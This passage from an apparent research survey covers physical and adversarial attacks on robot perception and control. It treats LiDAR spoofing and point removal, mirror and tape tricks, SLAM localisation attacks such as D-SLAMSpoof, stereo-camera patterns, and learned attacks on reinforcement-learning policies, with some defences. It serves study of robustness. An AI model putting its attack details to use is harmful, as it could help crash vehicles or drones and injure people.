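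Outdoors, the attack worked at up to 10 metres, but it weakened with distance and in daylight. It removed the points of a pedestrian who walked in front of a parked car. It removed all of an obstacle's points 85.4% of the time when the sensor was on a robot moving at 0.1 metres per second, and 83.6% when it was on a car moving at about 5 km/h. Imprecise aiming caused most of the failures.

Such low speeds are partly a safety precaution. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) also ran their removal tests at 5 km/h, at night on a private road.

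An attacker can also remove points by flooding the receiver with false signals, which replaces the true points with noise. In the 2023 measurements, removal worked on both generations of LiDAR, including models that resisted injection. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting cloud as nearly random, with no way to tell true points from false ones using the points alone. However, flooding is easy to notice because it abruptly changes the density of points, and its effect ends when the interference stops.

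Cleanly removing a tree's points would probably hide the tree from Xu's drone, but the attack would have to last about half a second, because the tree stays in the drone's merged scans until then. Noise would probably create false obstacles immediately, because some random points will land close to the drone.

Attackers may also be able to change a point cloud by means other than light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigates electromagnetic interference with the sensor's internal circuits, and *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* considers malware in the LiDAR that a remote signal activates. Malware would not require continuous aiming, but someone has to install it first.

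### Objects, mist and tape

A real object automatically obeys the ray and occlusion rules. Researchers have optimised the shapes of objects so that detectors miss a car with the object placed on it, or miss the object itself when it is on the road. Cao and colleagues point out that such objects must be manufactured very accurately. The objects also affect only a small part of the scene, and a shape designed for one detector may not work on another.

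An attacker can use a mirror to create a false object or hide a real one, without such optimisation. If a pulse travels 5 metres to a mirror and then 3 metres to a wall, the LiDAR records a point 8 metres away along the original ray, behind the mirror. If the mirror sends the pulse towards the sky, nothing comes back. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated both effects in controlled real-world tests and used simulation to study the consequences for driving.

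Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, placed materials that left a gap in the point cloud resembling an object's shadow. The detector then reported an object that wasn't there. They tested distances from 1 to 14 metres. Xu's drone would probably respond differently, because its sector format treats a gap as empty or unobserved space and gives it a high value. The same gap could therefore make a car brake and the drone fly towards it.

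Mist and smoke add scattered points where droplets or particles reflect the pulse, and they remove points behind them by blocking the light. Rain also causes false returns, which is one reason LiDARs discard very close points. An attacker can't choose which rays the mist or smoke affects, so the effect is an unusually severe form of random noise. Wind or a drone's own rotors would also disperse it.

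An attacker who puts material on the sensor can change the directions of points, which are otherwise fixed. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "perspective-shift" attack that uses tape over a LiDAR or camera, which a Munich group presented in August 2026. The name suggests that the tape bends the light after it leaves the LiDAR, which would make the sensor assign a return to the wrong direction. Laskov gives no measurements. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem for cameras, in which damage to the lens changes the estimated depth. In both attacks, the attacker has to touch the sensor beforehand but doesn't have to aim at a moving robot.

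### False motion data

A spinning LiDAR may take 0.1 seconds to complete a scan, and the robot moves during that time. Motion compensation shifts each point to correct for this, using the robot's estimated motion. If the velocity estimate is wrong by 1 metre per second, points within one scan end up as much as 10 centimetres out of place. Xu's drone merges five scans, the oldest taken 0.4 seconds before the newest, so the same error moves the oldest points by 40 centimetres. Over the same 0.4 seconds, an error of 10 degrees per second in the turning rate would shift a point at a distance of 5 metres by about 35 centimetres.

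These shifts can move points sideways as well as along the ray. They affect whole scans in a regular way, so they look more like a smooth deformation of the scene than a set of stray points. The figures are calculated from geometry, not measured in an attack on a drone. To cause such an error, an attacker has to corrupt the motion estimate, for example through the LiDAR.

### SLAMSpoof

Many robots estimate their position by scan matching. The program rotates and shifts the newest scan until it fits earlier scans or a stored map as well as possible:

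minimise Σᵢ e(T·pᵢ)²

Here T is the rotation and shift, and e is the distance from a moved point to the nearest part of the reference. SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) builds the map while locating the robot. No object detector is involved, so an attack can lead the robot to the wrong place without fooling a classifier.

How firmly a scan fixes the position depends on the matrix

H = Σᵢ JᵢᵀJᵢ

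where Jᵢ measures how fast point i's error changes as T changes. Suppose a corridor scan has 990 points on the side walls and 10 on the end wall. The side walls fix the robot's position across the corridor, while only the end wall fixes its position along it. If we ignore rotation, H is 990 in one direction and 10 in the other. Removing the ten end-wall points lowers the 10 to zero, and every position along the corridor then fits equally well.

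SLAMSpoof rates how vulnerable a location is to LiDAR spoofing. It scores each point by how much it helps determine the robot's position along the direction in which the scan constrains it least. A location is rated as vulnerable if the important points lie close together in one direction from the robot, because a single attack device can affect only about 80 degrees of the scan. The attack therefore does little harm where buildings surround the robot, while open areas with a few distinctive objects are more vulnerable.

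Nagata and colleagues simulated 16 positions for the device and tested three localisation programs, KISS-ICP, A-LOAM and hdl_localization. At the most vulnerable locations, an injected wall caused average position errors of 16.7, 4.1 and 3.0 metres respectively, though the errors for A-LOAM and hdl_localization varied greatly between runs. At moderately vulnerable locations, the wall still caused an average error of 7.7 metres in KISS-ICP, although the paper describes errors outside the most vulnerable locations as low. The score is therefore a useful guide to risk, but it does not clearly separate safe places from unsafe ones.

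The position of the device made a large difference. In another simulation, removing points caused an average error of 14.1 metres when the device was at the position chosen by the full method, and 1.1 metres when it was at random positions.

The team then attacked a real ground vehicle from up to 50 metres away. The table gives the resulting position errors in metres.

| Localisation program | Removal | Injection |
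|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 | 2.8 |

The abstract's figure of more than 4.2 metres for all three programs applies only to removal. Even the smallest error here is large for a car, which can touch a lane line after drifting 0.29 metres on a local road. Injection was usually stronger than removal in simulation but weaker in reality, probably because the real device could reach only some of the LiDAR's layers.

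Two conditions helped the attacker. The researchers limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, which made some places on the course more vulnerable, and the vehicle used only LiDAR to determine its position. As a possible defence, the researchers suggested adding an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation.

### D-SLAMSpoof and the inertial fallback

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) tested that suggestion and the assumption that surroundings with many features are safe. Two of its three target programs, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine LiDAR with an IMU, while the third, KISS-ICP, uses LiDAR alone.

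The older attack injects a curved wall at a fixed distance. This pulls the position estimate in several directions at once, so many of the errors cancel out. D-SLAMSpoof changes the attack in two ways.

1. It injects a flat wall or a right-angled corner, so that the false points pull the estimate in a consistent direction.
2. It moves the false wall towards and away from the robot. The program can mistake this movement for the robot's own.

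Scan matching has some protection against sudden jumps because it ignores pairs of points that are more than a set distance apart. The attack therefore works best when the wall moves by just under that distance between two scans.

In simulation, the researchers placed the device at 100 locations along each of three recorded campus routes and counted a position error of at least 3 metres as a success. The older attack succeeded 22.8% of the time and D-SLAMSpoof 87.2%. The new wall shapes needed about half the angular range of the curved wall.

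The real-world experiment took place indoors, with a VLP-16 and an IMU on a setup similar to a mobile robot. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time against all three programs. This rate comes from running each program 100 times on recorded data with different random starting conditions, not from 100 separate attacks. It shows that the programs failed reliably on those recordings, but is weaker evidence about other rooms and routes. The attack requires a known scan pattern, so LiDARs that randomise their timing may resist it.

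Combining the sensors evidently did not protect the position estimate. The defence in the same paper, ISD-SLAM, therefore keeps a second estimate that never uses the LiDAR, calculated by dead reckoning, which adds up the robot's measured movements from a known starting point.

1. It compares the direction and speed of travel in the two estimates and combines the differences into one score, D = w₁·E_direction + w₂·E_speed.
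2. If D exceeds a threshold, it discards the LiDAR estimate and switches to dead reckoning.
3. When the attack ends, it restarts the SLAM program to clear the accumulated error.
4. It joins the new path to the old one, using the assumption that the robot kept a constant velocity in between.

In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the detector caught 97% of the attacks. Switching also prevented the large jumps in position. The researchers tuned the two weights and the threshold on a different course from the test course, but they acknowledge that the weights are hard to choose when the route is unknown.

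The fallback may suit a ground robot better than a drone. Dead reckoning drifts, but a ground robot can limit the drift by counting wheel turns. For a drone that relies on its IMU alone, a constant acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a position error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds. A drone weaving between trees also doesn't keep a constant velocity.

Xu's quadrotor gets its position and velocity estimates from the type of program in which D-SLAMSpoof caused errors, and it uses its estimated motion to merge scans. A successful attack could therefore corrupt the policy's speed input and misplace real trees in the merged cloud, even in directions that the false light never reached.

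### Depth cameras

A stereo camera calculates depth by finding the same spot in two images. If the spot appears s pixels further to one side in the second image, its depth is

Z = f·B/s

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a shift of 43 pixels means a depth of 7.0 metres.

A repeated pattern produces several matches that look equally good. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, the program may match them at a shift of 53 pixels and compute a depth of 5.7 metres, or at 33 pixels and compute 9.1 metres. The point stays on the same camera ray but moves by metres, and a whole patch of surface can move with it. An attacker can cause this with a printed or projected pattern and does not have to synchronise anything with the sensor.

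The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes a study of this weakness led by Sara Rampazzi, who also worked on *You Can't See Me*. Her team found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle made part of the vehicle seem closer, which was enough to trigger braking. An ordinary striped fence can cause similar errors without an attacker. The announcement gives no error sizes or success rates, and the team will present the full study at a computer-security conference in November.

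Repeating a pattern doesn't always change the estimated depth much. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a small patch with a simple repeated pattern gave a depth of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres, so it optimises the gaps in the pattern. The Florida team found that a small pattern can be enough if the attacker places it carefully. The placement and the depth algorithm may explain the different results.

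Other studies test attacks under conditions closer to those a moving robot would face. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) recorded about 144 image pairs per test as a ground robot approached a patch and stopped 2 metres away. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole object with a texture that blends it into the background, and tests the attack in simulation and on real stereo images. *DoubleStar* (2022) targets obstacle avoidance in drones as well as vehicles, and uses lens flare to create false matches from a long distance.

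The table compares each physical route with the closest digital attack.

| Physical route | Closest digital attack | Shown on a moving platform or drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Injected LiDAR returns | Adding points, but usually replacing the true points behind them | Ground vehicle, no drone |
| Suppressed LiDAR returns | Removing points, or replacing them with noise | Small robot and car at about 5 km/h, no drone |
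| Shaped objects and mirrors | Adding a compact cluster, or removing a region | Controlled real tests of mirrors, with driving consequences in simulation |
| Mist and smoke | Random addition and removal | No, inferred from how LiDAR works |
| False motion data | Smoothly deforming or shifting the whole cloud | Position errors on a ground vehicle, with the effect on the cloud inferred from geometry |
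| Tape over the sensor | Shifting many points sideways together | Presented for car sensors, no measurements in Laskov's account |
| Patterns seen by stereo cameras | Moving a patch of points along their rays | Real vehicle and ground robot, and *DoubleStar* targets drones |

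## How does an attack on a control policy differ from an attack on a classifier?

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but an attack on a policy has to lower the return, which a wrong action doesn't always do. A drone that swerves left over an open field loses a little time, while the same swerve beside a tree causes a crash. The attacker therefore has to work out which wrong actions do harm and when, and what position they leave the robot in for the next attack.

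The theory of this problem is fairly well developed, but the experiments below all use policies that receive images or state vectors (short lists of quantities such as joint angles and speeds) rather than point clouds.

### Classifier attacks applied to policies

The first attacks on trained policies simply treated the policy as a classifier. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies that play four Atari video games. Each policy receives the last four screen images, in grey and 84 by 84 pixels in size, and outputs a preference for each possible move. The attack treats the preferred move as the correct label and takes one gradient step away from it:

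s′ = s + ε·sign(∇L)

Here s is the image input, L is the loss for the preferred move, and ε is the change to each pixel. This attack is a one-step version of the projected gradient search used against point-cloud classifiers.

With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an attack with a budget of ε = 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so storing the image in that format would erase such a small change, and the attacker would need access to the numbers that enter the network. Another version concentrated the same total change on a few pixels and did more damage. In Pong, it drew a false ball below the real one, which resembles adding a few false points to a point cloud.

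Huang's team also found that perturbations built on one policy lowered the score of a second policy trained on the same game from different random initial weights. The effect was weaker when the two policies also came from different training algorithms, but still significant in most games, especially with larger perturbation budgets. When the attack concentrated its changes on a few pixels, using a different algorithm made little difference in most cases. Because both policies have the same task, these results show transfer between networks rather than between tasks.

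The Atari policies seem easier to attack through a substitute than PointNet was in the 2018 study, where altered clouds rarely fooled a second network. One likely reason is that the 2018 attack searched for the smallest change that worked, while the Atari attack used its full perturbation budget. The Atari attack also had a new chance to cause a wrong move in every frame, and a few wrong moves can lose a game.

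### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

The Atari attack does not account for what happens after the wrong move. The standard model of those consequences is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states s, actions a, a reward R, a discount γ, and the probability p(w | s, a) that action a in state s leads to the next state w. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) added an attacker to this model. Each step of this state-adversarial version works as follows.

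1. The world is in state s.
2. The attacker replaces the observation with some s′ from a permitted set B(s).
3. The policy chooses an action using s′.
4. The world changes according to that action and the true state s.

The set B(s) is the perturbation budget. In most experiments, it contains every observation whose entries each differ from the true values by at most ε. For an attack on a LiDAR, it could contain every cloud the attacker can produce by changing distances on the rays it can reach. A false tree in the cloud changes only s′, whereas moving a real tree would also change s.

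Let V(s) be the return that a fixed policy π earns from state s under the worst possible attack. It satisfies the adversary's Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over s′ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s′) Σ_w p(w | s, a) [ R(s, a, w) + γV(w) ]

The false observation s′ affects only the robot's choice of action, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state s and that action. In the ordinary Bellman equation, the robot picks the action with the highest value, but here the attacker picks the observation that leads to the lowest value. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges from any initial guess for V, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

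In the model, the attacker's choice depends only on the current state, and a false observation affects only the current action. Neither assumption fits Xu and colleagues' quadrotor well, because a false point stays in its merged scans and also affects later decisions. One could add the recent false points to the state, but that would make the problem much larger.

### Why the best attack is a reinforcement-learning problem

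If the policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker's action is the choice of s′, and the attacker's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. The probability of reaching the next state w is

q(w | s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s′) p(w | s, a)

The attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP, so under the usual mathematical conditions there is an optimal attack that needs neither randomness nor memory. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for it.

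Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, ran that search with PPO, the algorithm that trained the three drones described earlier. Their attacking network receives the true state s and outputs a change Δ. The program clips s + Δ to the budget, passes it to the policy, observes the robot's reward and updates the attacking network. The attacker must be able to run the policy many times but doesn't need its gradients. The attack also needs the true state at every step, which someone attacking a real drone would have to measure separately.

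The same paper shows that a policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. In a small grid world, the policy was an exact table of the best move for each square. An attacker repeatedly sent the agent into a trap just by reporting a neighbouring square instead of the true one. A more robust encoder would not have helped, because the policy had no encoder.

### Why there may be no best policy under attack

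An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal in every state, and that policy can be deterministic. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that both properties can fail under attack, using an example with three states, A, B and C, arranged in a circle. The robot can stay or move to the next state. It earns 1 for moving from A to B and 1 for each step it stays in B or C. The discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. The attacker can make any state look like any other.

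| Policy | Return from A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in A, stay in B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attack, the first policy is the best one and earns 100 from every state. Under attack it earns nothing, because the attacker shows B when the robot is in A, and A when the robot is in B or C. The random policy ignores its observations, so the attacker can't influence it. Under attack, it does better from A than any deterministic policy.

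Starting from state B, the robot earns 100 only if it stays at every step, whatever the attacker shows it. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from state A, where the random policy earns 50. So no single policy can be best from every starting state.

The example is extreme, since real attackers usually can't disguise every state as every other. Despite the theorem, a designer can still rank policies by their average return over a set of starting states. The designer has to choose those states, though, because improving the worst case in one situation can make it worse in another.

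The theorem concerns stationary policies, which use only the current observation. Memory can help if the attacker follows a fixed rule, because the robot then faces a partially observable MDP, in which past observations contain useful information about the true state. In the grid world, a controller with eight memory states almost eliminated the effect of the attack, but the attacker in that test did not adapt to the new controller.

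### Four attack objectives

The simplest objective is to change the action as much as possible. Many continuous-control policies output an average action μ(s) and add random variation with covariance Σ. The maximal action difference attack looks for the s′ in B(s) that maximises

(μ(s) − μ(s′))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(s′))

This attack needs the policy's gradients but no estimate of future rewards. The gradient is zero at s′ = s, so the search needs some random noise to get started.

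The case for this objective comes from a bound in the 2020 paper. Let D be the largest total variation distance that an attack can cause between the policy's true and altered action probabilities (0 if they are identical, 1 if they don't overlap). The largest loss of return is then at most

2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R_max·D

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is about 19,800 times R_max. Since the return can't fall by more than 200 times R_max in any case, the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.01. It also works in only one direction. If the actions barely change, the loss is small, but a large change in the actions need not cause a large loss.

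A second objective uses a critic Q(s, a), which estimates the return after taking action a in state s. The attack minimises Q(s, π(s′)), where π is the policy and s′ is the perturbed observation. The first argument must be the true state s, because the critic has to evaluate the induced action in the real situation. Some earlier attacks used s′ there instead. This mistake is easy to make with PPO, because its critic estimates only the value of a state. Minimising that value over s′ finds an observation with a low estimated value, which may not trigger a harmful action.

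The quality of the critic also limits how well the attack works. The Robust Sarsa attack therefore trains a new critic on the finished policy and penalises that critic for large jumps in value between nearly identical actions.

A third objective is to train an adversary to minimise the return itself. Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared this objective with the others on four simulated walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The observations were state vectors of 11 to 111 numbers, and the budget limited how much each normalised number could change. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes.

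| Task and budget | No attack | Random noise | PPO's own critic | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

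The ordinary critic attack did less damage than random noise on two of the four robots. The learned adversary was the strongest attack on all four, and it made Ant and HalfCheetah walk backwards. The last two columns have a slight advantage because they report the best result over many attack settings. But the gap between the action-difference attack and Robust Sarsa is large, and it was even larger for a different Walker2d policy in the 2020 paper. On that policy, the action-difference attack, which changes the action as much as possible, lowered the return only from 4,620 to 4,469, while Robust Sarsa lowered it to 914.

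The fourth objective is to attack only when an attack does the most harm. An attacker can combine it with any of the other three.

### One attack and two possible moments

Suppose an attacker can alter a drone's observation once during a flight. Far from any obstacle, the attack can change the steering command by 0.9, and the resulting detour lowers the return by 1. Near a tree, the drone's readings make it harder to deceive, so the attack can change the command by only 0.4, but the drone crashes, which reduces the return by 100.

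| Moment | Change in action | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the obstacle | 0.9 | 1 |
| Near the obstacle | 0.4 | 100 |

An attacker who maximises the change in action acts far from the obstacle and does only 1% of the possible damage. With an accurate critic, the attacker would choose the right moment, because the critic estimates the two losses directly.

With two attacks, an attacker can choose badly even if it uses an accurate critic. Suppose the first attack can either cause a detour that lowers the drone's return by 5, or lower it by only 1 but turn the drone towards a tree, where the second attack causes a crash that lowers the return by 100. The usual critic estimates the return for a policy that acts without interference after the current step, so an attacker relying on it chooses the detour. A learned adversary can find the turn towards the tree because it optimises over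 the whole flight.

Timing fits into the same Bellman equation if the state includes the number of attacks left, k. At each step, the attacker compares two values:

- wait: the expected value of r + γV(w, k)
- attack with the best s′: the expected value of r + γV(w, k − 1)

The attacker chooses the lower one. In the example with one attack, the attacker should wait while the drone is far from the obstacle, because it can still make the drone lose 100 later.

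Practical methods use simpler rules. A common one, the strategically timed attack, compares the agent's best and worst actions and attacks when the gap between them is large. This rule finds moments when the choice of action matters, but it doesn't check whether the attacker can change that choice within the budget. Near the tree, for example, the worst action may be a sharp turn into the trunk that no permitted observation can trigger.

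He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the strategically timed attack on policies that play the Atari game Breakout from images. With full access to a policy trained with deep Q-learning, the gradient attack of 2017 lowered the score from 356 to 34, while the timed attack lowered it only to 58. When the attacker had to build the attack on a substitute policy, the timed attack did more damage, lowering the score to 68, compared with 118 for the gradient attack. The researchers attribute the timed attack's weaker result under full access to the difficulty of finding critical moments, but that doesn't explain why timing helped with the substitute. A timed attack may still be preferable when it does less damage, because it needs fewer interventions, and someone aiming a laser at a moving robot can interfere for two seconds much more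 easily than for two minutes.

### SEBA and attacks on images

The learned adversary worked best on short state vectors, but it loses its advantage when the policy receives images. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a black-box attack, targeted policies that perform five simulated robot-control tasks using colour images. It could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

1. A world model learns to predict the next image and reward, so that the attacker can generate artificial experience.
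2. A second network, the shadow critic, learns to estimate the robot's return under attack.
3. A generator learns to produce image changes that lower this estimate, while another network penalises changes that make the image look unnatural.
4. The training alternates between the shadow critic and the generator.

In the table, the action difference attack has full access to the policy, while the learned adversary and SEBA do not.

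| Task | No attack | Action difference | Learned adversary | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 29 | 272 | 1.6 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 150 | 631 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 39 | 326 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 26 | 593 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.3 | 332 | 1.3 |

SEBA removed at least 96% of the return on every task. The learned adversary was the weakest of the three attacks, although in theory it has the right objective. An 84 by 84 pixel image with three colours has 21,168 values, and trial and error is a very inefficient way to choose that many. SEBA instead uses its shadow critic to get a gradient that indicates how to change every pixel at once.

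Xu's quadrotor lies between these two cases, with 3,200 sector values. An attacker could make the search easier by choosing only the distance, angle and width of a false wall. The learned adversary might then work well again, and those three values are also closer to what a laser can control.

SEBA's critic has to learn from altered images. When Huang and colleagues trained it on clean images instead, the return under attack on Walker Walk rose from 36 to 118. As with the Q attack, this is probably because the attacker needs the value of the induced action in the true situation, and training on altered images with real rewards links that action to that situation.

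The attack can also steer a robot. In a separate test, the attacker tried to push one component of the action into a chosen range a tenth as wide as its full span. SEBA succeeded in 91% to 99% of steps, and projected gradient descent in 37% to 77%. A similar attack might keep a drone turning in one direction, which could be more dangerous than erratic steering.

SEBA was less dominant on three Atari games. In Pong, it lowered the score from 21 to 3, while PA-AD, an attack with full access to the policy, lowered it to −21, the worst possible score.

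Training SEBA took 160,000 steps in the environment and 800,000 queries to the policy, compared with 4 million of each for the learned adversary. Once trained, SEBA needs no more queries. At the quadrotor's rate of 50 commands per second, 160,000 steps would be about 53 minutes of flight, with many crashes. The attacker also needs to know the reward at each step. In practice, the attacker would probably need a copy of the drone or a good simulator.

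### STAR and the choice of inputs

An attacker can also choose which parts of the observation to change. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated four-wheeled robot that observes a state vector and has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. An attack that spread its budget over all the inputs made the robot stray slightly, but it still reached the goal with a nearly normal return. When the attack instead put most of the same budget into the inputs for the forward direction, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal, and its return dropped substantially.

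STAR, a white-box attack, learns this selection instead of relying on a person to guess the right direction. A soft mask weights each input and reduces changes to the inputs that matter little. A term in the objective rewards perturbations that are closely tied to the robot's states and actions and that lead the robot into a wide range of states, including vulnerable ones.

The example suggests that the usual L-infinity budget may describe an attack on a drone poorly. It lets the attacker change every sector a little, while a laser changes a few sectors a lot. If the inputs in the direction of flight matter most, an attacker who can reach only a narrow angle may be almost as effective as one who can reach every sector.

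### Attacks that use history

The attack that He and colleagues propose, the advantage-based adversarial transformer (AAT), chooses each perturbation using the earlier states, actions and perturbations. It first learns from recorded attacks how much better a perturbation was than the usual one in the same situation. This difference is the advantage A. To limit the effect of wildly optimistic estimates, AAT replaces it with

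A / (1 + λ|A|)

which always stays between −1/λ and 1/λ. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to produce perturbations with a high advantage. It looks back over several time spans at once, usually three, with the shortest covering five steps.

In Breakout, with image observations and an L2 limit on each perturbation, AAT lowered a PPO policy's score from 427 to 7, while the gradient attack lowered it to 41. When the attacks were built on a substitute policy, AAT lowered the score to 20 and the best competing method lowered it to 48. He and colleagues also report that AAT did better than the competing attacks on simulated robots with continuous actions, including a humanoid and a one-legged hopper, when it had full access to the policy. In a football simulation, the gradient attacks tended to make players lose the ball, while AAT tended to make them pass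 it to an opponent.

AAT depends heavily on its training data. In the game Seaquest, the deep Q-learning policy scored 2,385 without an attack. AAT lowered this to 360 after training on recordings of highly effective attacks, but only to 2,326 after training on random ones. Against the PPO policy, the version trained on random attacks did no damage. Using AAT therefore requires a fairly good attack to begin with.

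It is less clear why history should help. According to the theory above, the best attack on a policy without memory needs only the current state. AAT may do better because a sequence of past steps makes a good attack easier to learn, or because the game images don't contain the full state. On a drone that merges several scans, history would matter because the false points from earlier scans are still in the cloud, and the attacker has to account for them when placing the next ones.

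## Does fooling the perception module make the controller fail?

Fooling the perception module often doesn't make the controller fail. A car can miss a stop sign in many camera frames and still stop for it, and a GPS rule can keep a car in its lane even when its network misreads the road. But a modest error can also cause serious harm. A drone that follows the right person but draws the box around them too small will keep flying closer until it crashes.

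Task transfer refers to whether such errors affect the robot's behaviour. Most experiments on it involve attacks on cameras, so the LiDAR results have their own heading below.

### One perturbation and two tasks

Suppose a classifier and a policy share an encoder, as when a robot uses a downloaded PointNet. X is the cloud, written as one long list of coordinates, and L(X) is the classifier's loss, which the attacker wants to raise. C(X′) is the return that the robot loses by acting on a false cloud X′ while the world stays as it is. Acting on the true cloud loses nothing, so for a small change δ,

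C(X + δ) ≈ ∇C·δ

An attacker who targets the policy, and may change the cloud by an L2 distance of ε, moves along ∇C. This costs the robot ε‖∇C‖. An attacker who targets the classifier moves the same distance along ∇L, and the cost to the robot is

ε‖∇C‖·cos θ, where cos θ = ∇L·∇C / (‖∇L‖‖∇C‖)

The classifier attack therefore lowers the return by cos θ times as much as a policy attack of the same size. If the policy attack would lower the return by 50 and cos θ is 0.3, the classifier attack lowers it by 15. If cos θ is negative, the classifier attack slightly raises the return.

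Two unrelated directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, either positive or negative. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so the typical cosine is about 0.02 and the loss of 50 shrinks to about 1. Max pooling raises the cosine a little because only critical points receive a gradient. If the same 300 critical points determine both gradients, n is 900 and the typical cosine is 0.03.

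A shared encoder can make the two gradients much more similar than that. Let J be the matrix that records how much each feature changes when each coordinate changes, and let a and b be the gradients of L and C with respect to the features. By the chain rule, ∇L = Jᵀa and ∇C = Jᵀb, so

cos θ = aᵀJJᵀb / (‖Jᵀa‖‖Jᵀb‖)

For an encoder with two features, the vectors a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) are at right angles, so the classifier and the policy use the features in unrelated ways. If both features are equally sensitive to the points and respond to them independently, JJᵀ is the identity matrix and the cosine is 0. If the first feature is ten times as sensitive, JJᵀ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, because both attacks mainly change the sensitive feature. If b is (−1, 1) instead, the cosine is −0.98. The two attacks then change that feature in opposite directions,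 so the change that fools the classifier helps the robot.

The classifier's and the policy's gradients should align when both tasks rely on the same few very sensitive features, or when the label matters for the action. For example, a change that makes a tree trunk look like empty space to the classifier probably has a similar effect on the policy. If the policy has its own encoder, trained only on rewards, the attack must transfer to a different network as well as a different task.

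The approximation fails in several common situations. A large enough movement changes which points are critical, and adding or removing a point is not a small step. The return can also drop suddenly, since a slightly wide turn barely affects it until a rotor touches the trunk. If the budget limits the largest change in any coordinate instead of the L2 distance, the ratio of the two losses is ∇C·sign(∇L) divided by the sum of the absolute values in ∇C, rather than the cosine.

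If a well-trained policy already takes the best action, a small change to that action in any direction adds almost no loss, so ∇C is close to zero. The loss then grows with the square of the change, so turning 2 degrees too far adds four times as much loss as turning 1 degree too far. The cosine is not very informative here, and it is more useful to measure how much the classifier attack changes the action.

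### Thirty chances to see an obstacle

The calculation above covers a single cloud, but a robot usually gets many chances to notice an obstacle. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second and its LiDAR delivers ten clouds per second. The car can first see an obstacle from 40 metres away and has to start braking at 10 metres, so the detector has 30 clouds to find it in. An attack hides the obstacle in 90% of clouds.

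If the frames are independent and a single detection triggers the brakes, the attack has to work 30 times in a row. The probability of that is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

Many systems wait for several consecutive detections, because detectors sometimes report objects that don't exist. Suppose the car needs three in a row, and let f(n) be the probability that n frames contain no such run. For the first run to end at frame n, there must be three detections, a miss just before them and no run earlier. So

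f(n) = f(n − 1) − 0.1³ × 0.9 × f(n − 4)

with f(0) = 1 and f(3) = 0.999. After 30 frames, f is about 0.975, so the car misses the obstacle 97.5% of the time.

Neighbouring frames are rarely independent, because an obstacle looks much the same from 31 metres as from 30. In the extreme case, the attack works in every frame of 90% of approaches and in no frame of the other 10%. The braking rule then makes no difference, and the car fails to brake for the obstacle in 90% of approaches. The table also includes a weaker attack that hides the obstacle in half of the frames.

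| Braking rule | Hidden in 90% of frames, independent | Hidden in 50% of frames, independent | Hidden in 90% of approaches, fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | 4% | About one in a billion | 90% |
| Three in a row | 97.5% | 9% | 90% |

An attack's success rate per frame therefore helps very little in estimating the risk of a crash unless the braking rule and the correlation between frames are also known.

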